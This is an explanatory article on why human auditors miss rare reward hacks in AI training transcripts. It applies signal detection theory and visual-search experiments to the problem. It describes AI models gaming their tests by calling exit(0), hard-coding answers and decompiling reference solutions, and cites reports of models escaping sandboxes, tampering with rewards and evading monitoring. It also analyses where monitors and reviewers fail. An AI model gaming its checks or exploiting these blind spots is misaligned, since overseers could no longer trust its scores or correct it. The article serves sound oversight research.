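# How rarity and long review sessions affect human audits for reward hacks

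## What human auditors of training outputs are asked to find

In a human audit of training outputs, people read a set of the texts, programs and action logs that an AI model produced during training. They look for reward hacks, which are outputs that earned a high score without doing the task. Hacks are rare in many sets, and two findings from psychology suggest that auditors may miss them. People miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and detection often falls as a session goes on (the vigilance decrement). Most of the evidence for both comes from people looking at images rather than reading transcripts. Anyone who runs such an audit therefore has to ask whether rarity and long sessions make auditors miss hacks, and whether it helps to plant known hacks (seeded defects) among the outputs.

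### Training with an automatic verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. An engineer builds an environment, which consists of a task, such as fixing a bug in a small program, and the files and tools the task needs. The model attempts the task many times, and a transcript of each attempt records the model's written reasoning, its commands, their output, and its final answer. A verifier, which is a program or a second model, then scores each attempt. For code, the verifier often runs a set of tests and gives one point if they all pass and zero otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

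Nobody in this loop compares the attempt with what the engineer wanted. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the verifier tests the function on three fixed lists. A function that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers gets full marks, although it cannot sort any other list. This function is a reward hack, which is an output that earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

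Hard-coding the answers is one of 26 kinds of exploit in djinn, a library of coding problems that the research group EleutherAI used to study how hacking emerges. Each problem comes with two verifiers, one with a deliberate flaw and one without, and a hack is a program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the other. Real training has no such second verifier, because engineers who had one would train with it.

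Hacks also occur in real training runs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two from a run at OpenAI. In one, the model used the command exit(0) to leave the environment before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Training reinforced both hacks, and they spread to nearly every environment before engineers fixed the flaws that allowed them.

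Reward hacking can do more harm than producing a few wrong scores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on 80 real environments where hacking had happened or was possible. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed computer system meant to contain it, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. Earlier that year, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on another model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

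### Why people read what the verifier has passed

Engineers can repair a flaw once they know of it, so the harder task is noticing it. When Baker and colleagues wrote, the only general strategy was for people to watch the model for unintended behaviour, which Baker and colleagues doubted would scale. Laboratories have since given much of the reading to other models, largely because there is too much for people to read. For Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), software scanned about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement learning, and flagged 9.2 million, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found four break-ins to outside computer systems, but it was not looking for reward hacks.

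Automatic monitors also miss hacks. Baker and colleagues had a language model watch for the two hacks above. It caught 95% of them when it could read the trained model's reasoning, and 60% when it could read only the actions and final outputs. A plain text search could find these crude hacks afterwards, so the rates are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch subtler ones. The same run also produced hacks that worked only on particular problems. In some the model wrote empty stubs where test coverage was poor, and in others it decompiled a leftover file that held the reference solution.

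Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, calls human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, and builds test tasks around known hacks that software can recognise with certainty. Engineers can use these tasks to measure how often models use those hacks, but not to find out what else happened in an ordinary training run.

Human reviewers still have several roles. At NIST, the US standards agency, they validated each case of successful cheating that a transcript-review tool reported. The UK AI Security Institute used examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases its monitor misses, and it treats its published rates as lower bounds. At Anthropic, people decide what to do about environments that automatic monitors have flagged. Some of those reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer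 than they should have. Anthropic has not published how often this happened, or whether tiredness or an expectation of false flags contributed.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In this example, an auditor reads 10,000 transcripts that the verifier has passed and marks each one as hacked or clean. Fifty of them contain a reward hack, so the prevalence, the share of reviewed items that contain a target, is 0.5%. The counts below are invented but plausible.

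| | Transcript contains a hack | Transcript is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor reports a hack** | 40 hits | 199 false alarms | 239 |
| **Auditor reports nothing** | 10 misses | 9,751 correct rejections | 9,761 |
| **Total** | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real hacks that the auditor reports, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean transcripts that the auditor wrongly reports, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Because clean transcripts far outnumber hacks, even this 2% rate makes five of every six reports in the table wrong. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. This auditor classifies 97.9% of the transcripts correctly, while someone who marked every transcript clean without opening it would classify 99.5% correctly.

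In practice, the misses also go unnoticed. The auditor's employer can check the 239 reports, but nobody has a reason to reopen the other 9,761 transcripts, which include the 10 missed hacks.

Reading all 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, which is why auditing the whole set involves long sessions. Auditors could read a sample instead, but a random 200 of these transcripts would contain one hack on average, and about 36% of such samples would contain none for even the most attentive reader to find. Widespread hacks are easier to find. If half the transcripts contained one, a sample of ten would almost certainly include a hack. Consistent with this, Baker and colleagues report that their researchers noticed exit(0) at the same time as the automatic monitor did.

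The prevalence an auditor meets also depends on how the transcripts were filtered beforehand. If a monitor first removes 95% of the hacks from the standing example, two or three remain, and prevalence drops from 0.5% to roughly 0.025%. A better monitor therefore leaves fewer hacks in the unflagged transcripts but makes those that remain harder for a person to find. Prevalence is much higher for an auditor who reads only the flagged transcripts, because a decent monitor flags many real hacks.

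### How common hacks are known to be

Published rates of cheating vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate at the high end, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

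None of these numbers can be used to estimate how common cheating is in a training set. A test of cheating has to give the model some way to cheat, whereas many tasks in a training mix may have no useful shortcut. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also includes more than exploiting flaws in scoring. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. Finally, the test measures finished models, which their developers may already have trained to cheat less.

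The rate of hacking can also rise quickly during training. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with a Qwen model, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, in which hacking emerged in every observed run within about 80 to 100 training steps. The model then hacked 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. A rare hack may soon become common, so an audit is most useful while the hack is still hard to find.

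Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its published safety report on the model, covers the monitoring of behaviour during training. According to *Section 4a* of an unofficial online summary of the card, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Monitoring flagged attempts to gain more access than the task allowed in about 0.2%. According to the summary's *Reward Hacking* section, Anthropic used summarising software to review several hundred thousand transcripts. At those rates, a set of 10,000 would contain about five attempts to get round network restrictions, one success and 20 attempts to gain excess access, compared with the 50 hacks in the standing example. The rates cover only particular behaviours that software detected, so the rate for hacks of every kind could well be higher.

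Reward hacks are probably more prevalent in some kinds of task. Digital Applied (2026), writing about Anthropic's system card of June 2026, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, the model showed a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes, with 6% actively exploitative. The 24% is not an estimate of prevalence, because a model can be aware of a grader without hacking it. In spring 2026 Anthropic also flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix, but this figure doesn't measure prevalence either, because it counts environments rather than outputs and the problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations.

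Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions from ordinary use and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%. A prevalence of 0.5% is well within the range of all these figures, but in a particular training run, the behavior an auditor is looking for could be twenty times rarer or much more common.

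### Estimating hacks too rare to count

If a hack occurs about once in a million attempts, measuring its rate by direct counting takes millions of attempts. EleutherAI tried to reduce that number with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes a rare event happen often and then corrects the estimate for that interference.

The researchers took GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained a copy of it on coding problems paired directly with hacked solutions, with no reasoning in between. When this copy, the donor, then wrote out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning often led towards a hack. The researchers took the first words of that reasoning, gave them to the model under study as the start of its own, and let it finish. Each resulting hack counted only in proportion to how natural its opening was:

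estimated hack rate = average of [ (1 if the attempt is a hack, otherwise 0) × p ÷ q ]

Here p is the probability that the studied model would have written that opening unprompted, and q is the probability that the donor would. If the donor writes an opening once in 100 runs and the studied model once in a million, a hack that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack.

EleutherAI checked importance sampling against direct counts of hacks in 64 attempts per problem at several early points in training. At the first point, about 10,000 attempts yielded two hacks. The measured rate was about three in ten thousand, but importance sampling estimated about three in a billion. The estimates came close to the measured rate only once hacks were common enough to count directly, and some later estimates exceeded 100%, an impossible rate. The method therefore cannot certify that a training run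 is free of hacks.

The trend in the estimates across the first few saved versions of the model did better, perfectly separating the kinds of exploit that later passed a 10% rate from those that did not. But there were only 16 cases, and most of the negative ones came from models never trained to exploit anything, which made the task easy. The studied model had also learned from examples of hacks rather than through reinforcement learning.

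The reason the method failed may be the more useful result for human auditors. The borrowed openings were about exploiting the verifier, but most early hacks did not begin that way. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the real hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At an early point in training, 62.5% of 56 hacks contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 later, when hacking was frequent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a separate finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit written rationale. If EleutherAI's pattern holds in real training runs, an auditor who skims for explicit statements of intent will catch most hacks once they are common but miss most of them while they are rare, when most look like ordinary poor code.

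## What detection theory predicts when hacks are rare

An auditor can miss a hack by judging the evidence too weak to report, or by stopping before reaching it. Signal detection theory deals with the first kind of miss. With a few assumptions, it gives the number of hacks that an ideal auditor would report, which can be surprisingly low when hacks are rare.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Detection theory represents an auditor's suspicion after reading a transcript as a single number, x. A deleted test file raises x, and a sensible explanation for the deletion lowers it. Even among clean transcripts, x varies because honest programs sometimes contain odd shortcuts and an auditor's judgement changes from day to day. The theory models the values for clean transcripts as a bell curve and the values for hacked transcripts as a second bell curve further to the right.

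Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets the scale so that both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the clean curve's mean at 0 and the hacked curve's mean at d′. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. At d′ = 0 the auditor cannot tell hacked transcripts from clean ones, and at d′ = 4 the curves barely overlap.

The auditor still has to turn x into a decision. In the theory, the auditor reports every transcript whose x exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c. The hit rate is the part of the hacked curve to the right of c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the clean curve to the right of c. Raising the cut-off lowers both. If d′ is 2 and the cut-off lies midway between the peaks, at 1, the hit rate is 84% and the false-alarm rate 16%. (Some papers measure c from this midpoint, so that zero means a neutral criterion.)

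Researchers can also work backwards from an auditor's results:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The auditor in the standing example, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, has a d′ of about 2.9 and a cut-off of about 2.05. An auditor with the same cut-off but a d′ of 2 would find 24 of the 50 hacks instead of 40. The calculations below assume d′ = 2, which represents hacks that are moderately hard to recognise.

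### The cut-off with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, and that misses and false alarms each have a fixed cost. After reading a transcript, the auditor can compare the expected costs of the two possible answers. Reporting it costs something only if it is clean, and staying silent costs something only if it contains a hack. The auditor should therefore report it when

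P(hack given x) × cost of a miss > P(clean given x) × cost of a false alarm

Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities. It multiplies the odds before reading, p/(1−p), where p is the prevalence, by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the hacked curve at x divided by the height of the clean curve at x. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives a simple rule: report the transcript when the likelihood ratio exceeds

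β = ((1−p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for x gives the cut-off:

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

In the running example, p is 0.5%, so (1−p)/p is 199. The table shows what an ideal auditor with a d′ of 2 would do with the 10,000 transcripts.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | β | Cut-off | Hacks found, of 50 | False alarms |
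|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 199 | 3.65 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 20 times | 9.95 | 2.15 | 22 | 157 |
| 199 times | 1 | 1.00 | 42 | 1,580 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal auditor finds about 5% of the hacks, because a transcript has to look very suspicious before it is more likely hacked than clean, and few hacks look that suspicious. This auditor makes about 49 errors, nearly all of them misses, while someone who reported nothing would make 50, so reading the transcripts is hardly worth the trouble. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the auditor should report any transcript with more than a 1 in 21 chance of containing a hack.

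Rarity alone greatly lowers the ideal auditor's hit rate. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and d′ is 2, the ideal auditor catches 84% of hacks when half the transcripts contain hacks, 46% when a tenth do, 10% when one in a hundred does, and 5% at the prevalence in the standing example. The auditor is equally able, attentive and thorough in every case, so a low hit rate for rare hacks is not in itself a sign of tiredness or carelessness.

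Better discrimination can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and d′ rises from 2 to 3, the ideal auditor finds 38 hacks instead of 22, and false alarms fall from 157 to 117. A tool that ran each program on fresh inputs might have this effect, because it would give the auditor new evidence. Telling the auditor to be more suspicious only moves the cut-off, so it can reduce misses only by adding false alarms.

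The exact numbers are very sensitive to the shape of the bell curves' tails. For example, the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. With Laplace curves of the same spread and separation, no transcript could look more than about 17 times as likely to come from the hacked group as from the clean one, so the ideal auditor would report nothing if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Real hacks also vary more than a single curve allows. A program that calls exit(0) is much easier to recognise than one that handles most inputs correctly and fakes the rest.

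### Whose costs set the criterion

Suppose a colleague takes ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm. A miss that is 20 times as bad as a false alarm is then equivalent to losing a little over three hours of work, and one that is 199 times as bad is equivalent to losing about 33 hours, or most of a working week. An employer who would give up that much time to avoid missing a hack should want the auditor to produce 1,580 false alarms, which would take about 260 hours to dismiss.

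The auditor may face quite different consequences. A colleague will correct a false alarm, but a miss usually goes unnoticed. An auditor who responds sensibly to those incentives will set a high cut-off and miss most of the hacks. The incentives are then the cause of the misses, and more diligence would not prevent them.

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, give the most direct evidence that payoffs matter in this way. They asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and how much people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People detected fewer targets when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection brought performance back up. A model in which people maximise their reward predicted detection in all conditions, provided it treated their perception of rewards as non-linear.

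An employer of auditors cannot fully copy these rewards. The experimenters knew which scenes contained a target, so they could penalize every miss. The employer does not know which transcripts contain missed hacks, so it can penalize misses only on hacks planted in advance.

The harm from missing a hack in an audit is also hard to judge. The formula counts each of the 50 hacks separately, but engineers who learn of one can often repair the flaw that allowed the others. If all 50 exploit the same flaw and the auditor has an independent 5% chance of reporting each, there is a 92% chance of at least one report. If they exploit 50 different flaws, the same auditor leaves 47 or 48 of those flaws undiscovered on average. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because an auditor who finds one kind of hack innocent-looking will probably pass over it every time.

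According to Landy, when prevalence or payoffs change, people typically move their criterion in the right direction but less far than the formula prescribes. Psychologists call this conservatism, and inspection researchers call it "sluggish beta". The term "conservatism" is confusing because someone who moves too little when targets become rare ends up with a less conservative criterion than the ideal observer.

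The finding holds in several kinds of task. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, Chi and Drury had ten people accept or reject computer-generated images of chips based on the numbers printed on them, and varied the defect rate and payoffs. Of the five models they tested, the one that fit best assumed that people maximise expected utility, adjusted for sluggish beta. The sample was small, but in 2026 *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reported the same pattern with about 200 people in each of five conditions. Whenever people should have shifted a criterion, they did not shift it far enough.

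An auditor who adjusts the cut-off too little can find either more or fewer hacks than the ideal auditor. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and an auditor moves only half as far from the neutral cut-off as the formula requires. This auditor sets the cut-off at 2.32 instead of 3.65 and finds about 19 hacks, with about 100 false alarms, while the ideal auditor finds two or three hacks. Now suppose the employer announces that a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, which should cancel the effect of rarity. An auditor who adjusts fully for rarity but only half as much as required for the greater harm of a miss also ends up at 2.32, and finds 19 hacks while the ideal auditor finds 42.

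Researchers disagree about why people fall short. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, found that people's criteria were best explained as responses to distorted probabilities and to the subjective value of the money on offer. This is close to Navalpakkam and colleagues' view that people optimise well by their own valuations. Landy also mentions that people may be optimal for noise that does not follow a bell curve. But Landy's overall reading is that people are poorly equipped to choose the best criterion when prevalence is far from 50%, as it is in all audits for rare hacks. An employer would do better to measure what auditors do under a new payoff scheme than to assume the formula will predict it.

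### Missing a hack by stopping early

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor reads the whole transcript before deciding. But a transcript may contain hundreds of commands and thousands of lines of output, with the hack in one of them. An auditor who skims will sometimes declare the transcript clean without looking at the line that contains the hack.

The standard model of search gives the chance of having come across the target by time t:

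P(found by time t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ is the average time the searcher would take to find the target if the search never stopped early. The formula assumes random search, in which the searcher keeps returning to places they have already checked, so their chance of finding the target is the same at every moment. They find 39% of targets by τ/2, 63% by τ and 95% by 3τ.

Suppose τ is five minutes for the transcripts in the standing example. An auditor who spends five minutes on each reaches the relevant passage in about 32 of the 50 hacked transcripts. Cutting the time to two and a half minutes saves more than 400 hours over the whole set, but the auditor then reaches the passage in only about 20.

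In a completely systematic search, by contrast, the auditor reads every line once at a steady pace. If the hack is equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript, the chance of having reached it rises in proportion to the time spent, up to 100% at the end. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger note in *Two-component model of security inspection* that random search usually fits inspection data well, but those data come from people inspecting objects and images. Text has an order, so auditors who read from top to bottom may be closer to systematic search. If they tend to stop early, they will miss hacks near the end of a transcript far more often than hacks near the beginning.

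Stopping early can also be rational. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* extends earlier work in which the same researchers calculated the best working speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. A simple version of this balance for random search shows how rarity enters. Let V be the value of finding a hack, in minutes of the auditor's time. After t minutes without success, one more minute of search finds a hack with a probability of about (p/τ) × e^(−t/τ). The minute is worth spending as long as this probability times V is more than one, so for rare hacks the best time to stop is approximately

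t = τ × ln(pV/τ)

If the value of finding a hack, V, is 40 hours, τ is five minutes and prevalence is 0.5%, the auditor should stop reading a transcript after about 4.4 minutes. That gives a 58% chance of reaching any hack in it. At a prevalence of 5%, the auditor should stop after about 16 minutes, which raises the chance to 96%. If V is less than about 17 hours, the auditor should not open the transcripts in the standing example at all. As with the criterion, the best stopping time depends on whether V is the value to the employer or to the auditor.

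### Combining search and decision

Colin Drury, an industrial engineer who studied factory inspection, combined visual search theory and signal detection theory into one model in 1975. The inspector first has to find the suspicious spot and then has to judge it correctly:

P(hack reported) = P(auditor reaches it) × P(auditor judges it a hack, having reached it)

More time raises the first probability towards 100%, but the hit rate levels off at the second probability. An auditor who spends a time τ on each transcript and applies the neutral cut-off has a hit rate of 63% × 84%, or 53%. If rarity leads this auditor to halve the reading time and raise the cut-off to 2.15, the hit rate falls to 39% × 44%, or 17%, which is about nine of the 50 hacks.

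Ghylin and colleagues tested the model on 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a home-made bomb. The model accounted for about 80% of the variation in the timing of both hits and false alarms. Screeners who had trained on a computer programme were faster at both searching and the rest of the task when they correctly reported a bomb. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports similar success across 11 data sets, with a correlation between model and data above 0.8 in all but one.

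A good fit to response times is only indirect evidence that people search and decide in two steps, because other models can produce similar curves. The screeners' test also could not show what happens when targets are rare, because half the bags contained bombs.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, modeled how prevalence affects search. In their model, the searcher attends to one item at a time and compares each with an identification threshold, the amount of evidence needed to call it a target. A separate quitting threshold determines when the searcher gives up and answers that there is no target. Rare targets raise the identification threshold and lower the quitting threshold, so people need more evidence to report a target and stop searching sooner. Sensitivity did not change with prevalence in their experiments,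 and a model with only one overall criterion did not fit the results.

The identification threshold applies to each item, so false alarms add up over a long transcript. If an auditor has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each of 40 separate passages, more than half of all clean transcripts will produce at least one. To bring the rate down to 2% per transcript, the auditor needs a cut-off of 3.29, which allows about one false alarm in 2,000 passages. If the hack is visible in a single passage with a d′ of 2, the stricter cut-off reduces the chance of recognising it from 48% to 10%. The calculation treats passages as independent, whereas a real auditor can check a doubtful passage against the rest of the transcript. Still, it suggests that long transcripts make subtle hacks harder to recognise as well as harder to reach.

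### A challenge to the quitting threshold

In some search tasks, the searcher never decides when to quit. A sonar operator, for example, watches a moving display and responds only when a target appears. If early quitting caused most of the misses, rarity should increase misses much less in such a task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. They had 193 people look for a letter T or L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw a series of still displays for six seconds each, and others watched shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes. Targets appeared in 10% or 40% of the still displays, or of the equivalent six-second periods in the moving display.

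Rarity lowered detection from 48.4% to 43.5% overall, and the researchers found no sign that the drop was smaller for moving displays. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for both letters at once. One letter appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, so half of all displays contained a target and people had no reason to quit sooner for the rarer letter. They still detected the rarer letter less often (36.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the more common one).

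Becker and colleagues explain these results with an activation threshold. In their account, a quick first impression of the whole display gives each item a level of activation, which is higher for items that stand out or resemble the target. The searcher examines only items above a threshold, and the threshold rises when targets are rare. In a still display, the searcher then runs out of items to examine sooner and stops sooner. In a moving display, the searcher doesn't stop early but examines fewer items closely.

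The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody measured the activation threshold. A stricter judgement of each item could also explain the results. Becker and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because an earlier eye-tracking study of rare targets found that in 76% of misses, people never looked at the target. But they did not track eyes in their own experiments, and people took part from home, so some may have looked away from the moving display. They also did not find a difference between still and moving displays, but this is weaker evidence than showing that the two effects are equal.

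If the account holds for text, an auditor could scroll through an entire transcript and still give the hack no attention, because nothing about it stood out. A minimum reading time would prevent early quitting but would not solve this problem. Eye-catching words like "bypass" or "cheat" would not help much either while hacks are rare, if most early hacks contain no such words, as EleutherAI found. Telling auditors to examine specific things in every transcript, such as each change to a test file, might work better, because they would not be choosing passages by first impression.

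### What the automatic checks leave for people

Filtering the transcripts beforehand changes the prevalence of hacks, and therefore the best cut-off. Suppose an automatic monitor first reads the 10,000 transcripts and flags 85% of the hacks and 5% of the clean transcripts. Monitors have similar rates on MALT, a collection of labelled agent transcripts. The monitor splits the set as follows.

| | Hacked | Clean | Total | Prevalence |
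|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 42.5 | 497.5 | 540 | 7.9% |
| **Not flagged** | 7.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,460 | 0.08% |

Hacks are about 16 times as common in the flagged queue as in the original set, and about one-sixth as common in the remainder. A stricter verifier likewise makes hacks rarer among the outputs it passes.

The auditor should use very different cut-offs for the two groups. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal auditor with a d′ of 2 should use a cut-off of 0.73 in the flagged queue, and finds 38 of the hacks with about 115 false alarms. In the unflagged remainder, the cut-off should be 3.07, and the auditor finds one hack with about ten false alarms. Together the monitor and the auditor find 39 hacks, compared with 22 for the auditor alone, so the monitor is worth having. But at five minutes per transcript, reading the flagged queue takes 45 hours, while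 reading the remainder takes nearly 790 hours and finds only one more hack.

This calculation is probably too optimistic about the remainder. It assumes that the auditor can recognise the hacks the monitor missed as easily as the ones it caught, but the monitor may have missed many of them because they look like ordinary work.

Reviewers can also misjudge flagged transcripts. At a prevalence of 7.9%, most flags are false, and a reviewer who considers both kinds of error equally bad should dismiss about 59% of the correct flags. This is one possible reason some reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct flags on training environments, but detection theory alone is not enough to confirm it.

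Manufacturers have faced a more extreme version of this problem. Drury, writing in See and colleagues, observes that people become ineffective at detecting defects once defect rates fall to one in a million. Manufacturers then look for the conditions that produce defects, such as a drift in the average size of a part, which they can measure even when every part they inspect is sound. Hacks are more common than that in the unflagged transcripts here, at about 800 per million, but engineers could similarly examine the verifiers and environments for exploitable flaws, such as weak tests, which they can find even if no model has exploited them yet.

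## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

Detection theory predicts that even an ideal auditor will miss a larger share of hacks when hacks are rare. Psychologists study this in people by having them search hundreds or thousands of pictures and varying the share that contain a target. Each picture usually stays on the screen until the searcher answers, much as a transcript stays open until the auditor closes it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, contrasts this with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for signals that soon disappeared.

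### Misses at 50%, 10% and 1% prevalence

Much of this research goes back to *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). People searched artificial displays that somewhat resembled X-ray images of baggage, answered whether each contained a target, and then learned whether they were right. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that they missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. At these rates, an auditor would miss three or four of 50 hacks if half the items reviewed contained a hack, and 15 if one in a hundred did.

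Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner attributed missed targets to early quitting. They proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no target" spend less and less time on each search, until they give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target.

Researchers have since found the same rise in misses when people search for letters, road hazards, cancers in mammograms and diseased skin, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. All of these tasks involve looking at images, and none requires people to follow an argument or a program. Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, may be a little closer to auditing because it depends more on judgement than on search. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people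 missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

### Kinds of target that hardly ever appear

An auditor looks for many kinds of hack at once, some much rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied a similar problem using data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search simulated X-ray images of hand luggage for 78 prohibited items. They analysed more than 20 million searches according to iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening*, or about 200 million according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Either number is large enough to measure how often people find items that almost never appear.

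Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the 78 items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found only 27% of these when they appeared. The detection rate was close to linear in the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each halving of frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Rarity may not be the only reason for the gap. The data came from a commercial game rather than a controlled experiment, so the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. The analysis covered only players who had already seen examples of all 78 items, but they would still have had far less practice with the rare ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two equally simple letters at once, the rarer letter's disadvantage was less than five percentage points. But that letter still appeared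 in 10% of displays, far more often than the rare items in the game.

Auditors would have the same lack of practice with unusual hacks. If the 50 hacks in the standing example were spread evenly over the 26 kinds of exploit in djinn, each kind would appear in about two of the 10,000 transcripts, a prevalence of 0.02%. An auditor who performed like the players would find most hacks of the common kinds but miss most of the unusual ones, which engineers are also least likely to know about already.

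### Did people fail to see the target or press the wrong key?

Someone who has pressed the "no target" key hundreds of times may press it again out of habit and realise a moment later that there was a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that this explained most misses of rare targets. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and other objects. Each person searched 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes, usually spending less than three seconds on each. Half the people could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

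| Prevalence | Misses by people who could not correct | Misses by people who could correct, before corrections | Misses by the same people, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People used the extra key almost entirely to correct misses. Even people without the key slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare target, although nobody told them about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the targets they missed but answered too fast, and that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them.

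The experiment was too small for such a firm conclusion. After corrections, people still missed 4% of common targets and 10% of rare ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The evidence about habit is stronger. Corrections removed well over half of the misses at 2% prevalence, so habit clearly caused many errors in this task.

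Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, then gave people the same chance to correct their answers while searching more realistic images of bags. People still frequently missed some types of rare targets. According to Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, later evidence shows that correction makes only a marginal difference when the search is difficult. People can correct a slip only after noticing the target, and in a difficult search they often never notice it.

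Two other findings suggest that haste is not the whole explanation. If pressing the same key over and over made people hasty, they should also become hasty when nearly every display contains a target. When Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of simulated bags, people made more false alarms but did not give their frequent "yes" answers any faster, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2010) in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also reports eye-tracking evidence that people look directly at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer, and correcting a key press cannot help them recognise a target they never looked at.

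The account of Van Wert and colleagues fits slow reading much better. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses explain misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and see fewer than 100 in a day. An auditor who spends five minutes on a transcript is slower still and has ample time to notice a slip. The remaining misses come from stopping early, overlooking the important line, or reading it and judging it innocent. A button that reopens the previous transcript will not recover those misses, but it is easy to add and worth having, particularly for auditors who move quickly through short outputs.

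### The average effect across 29 publications

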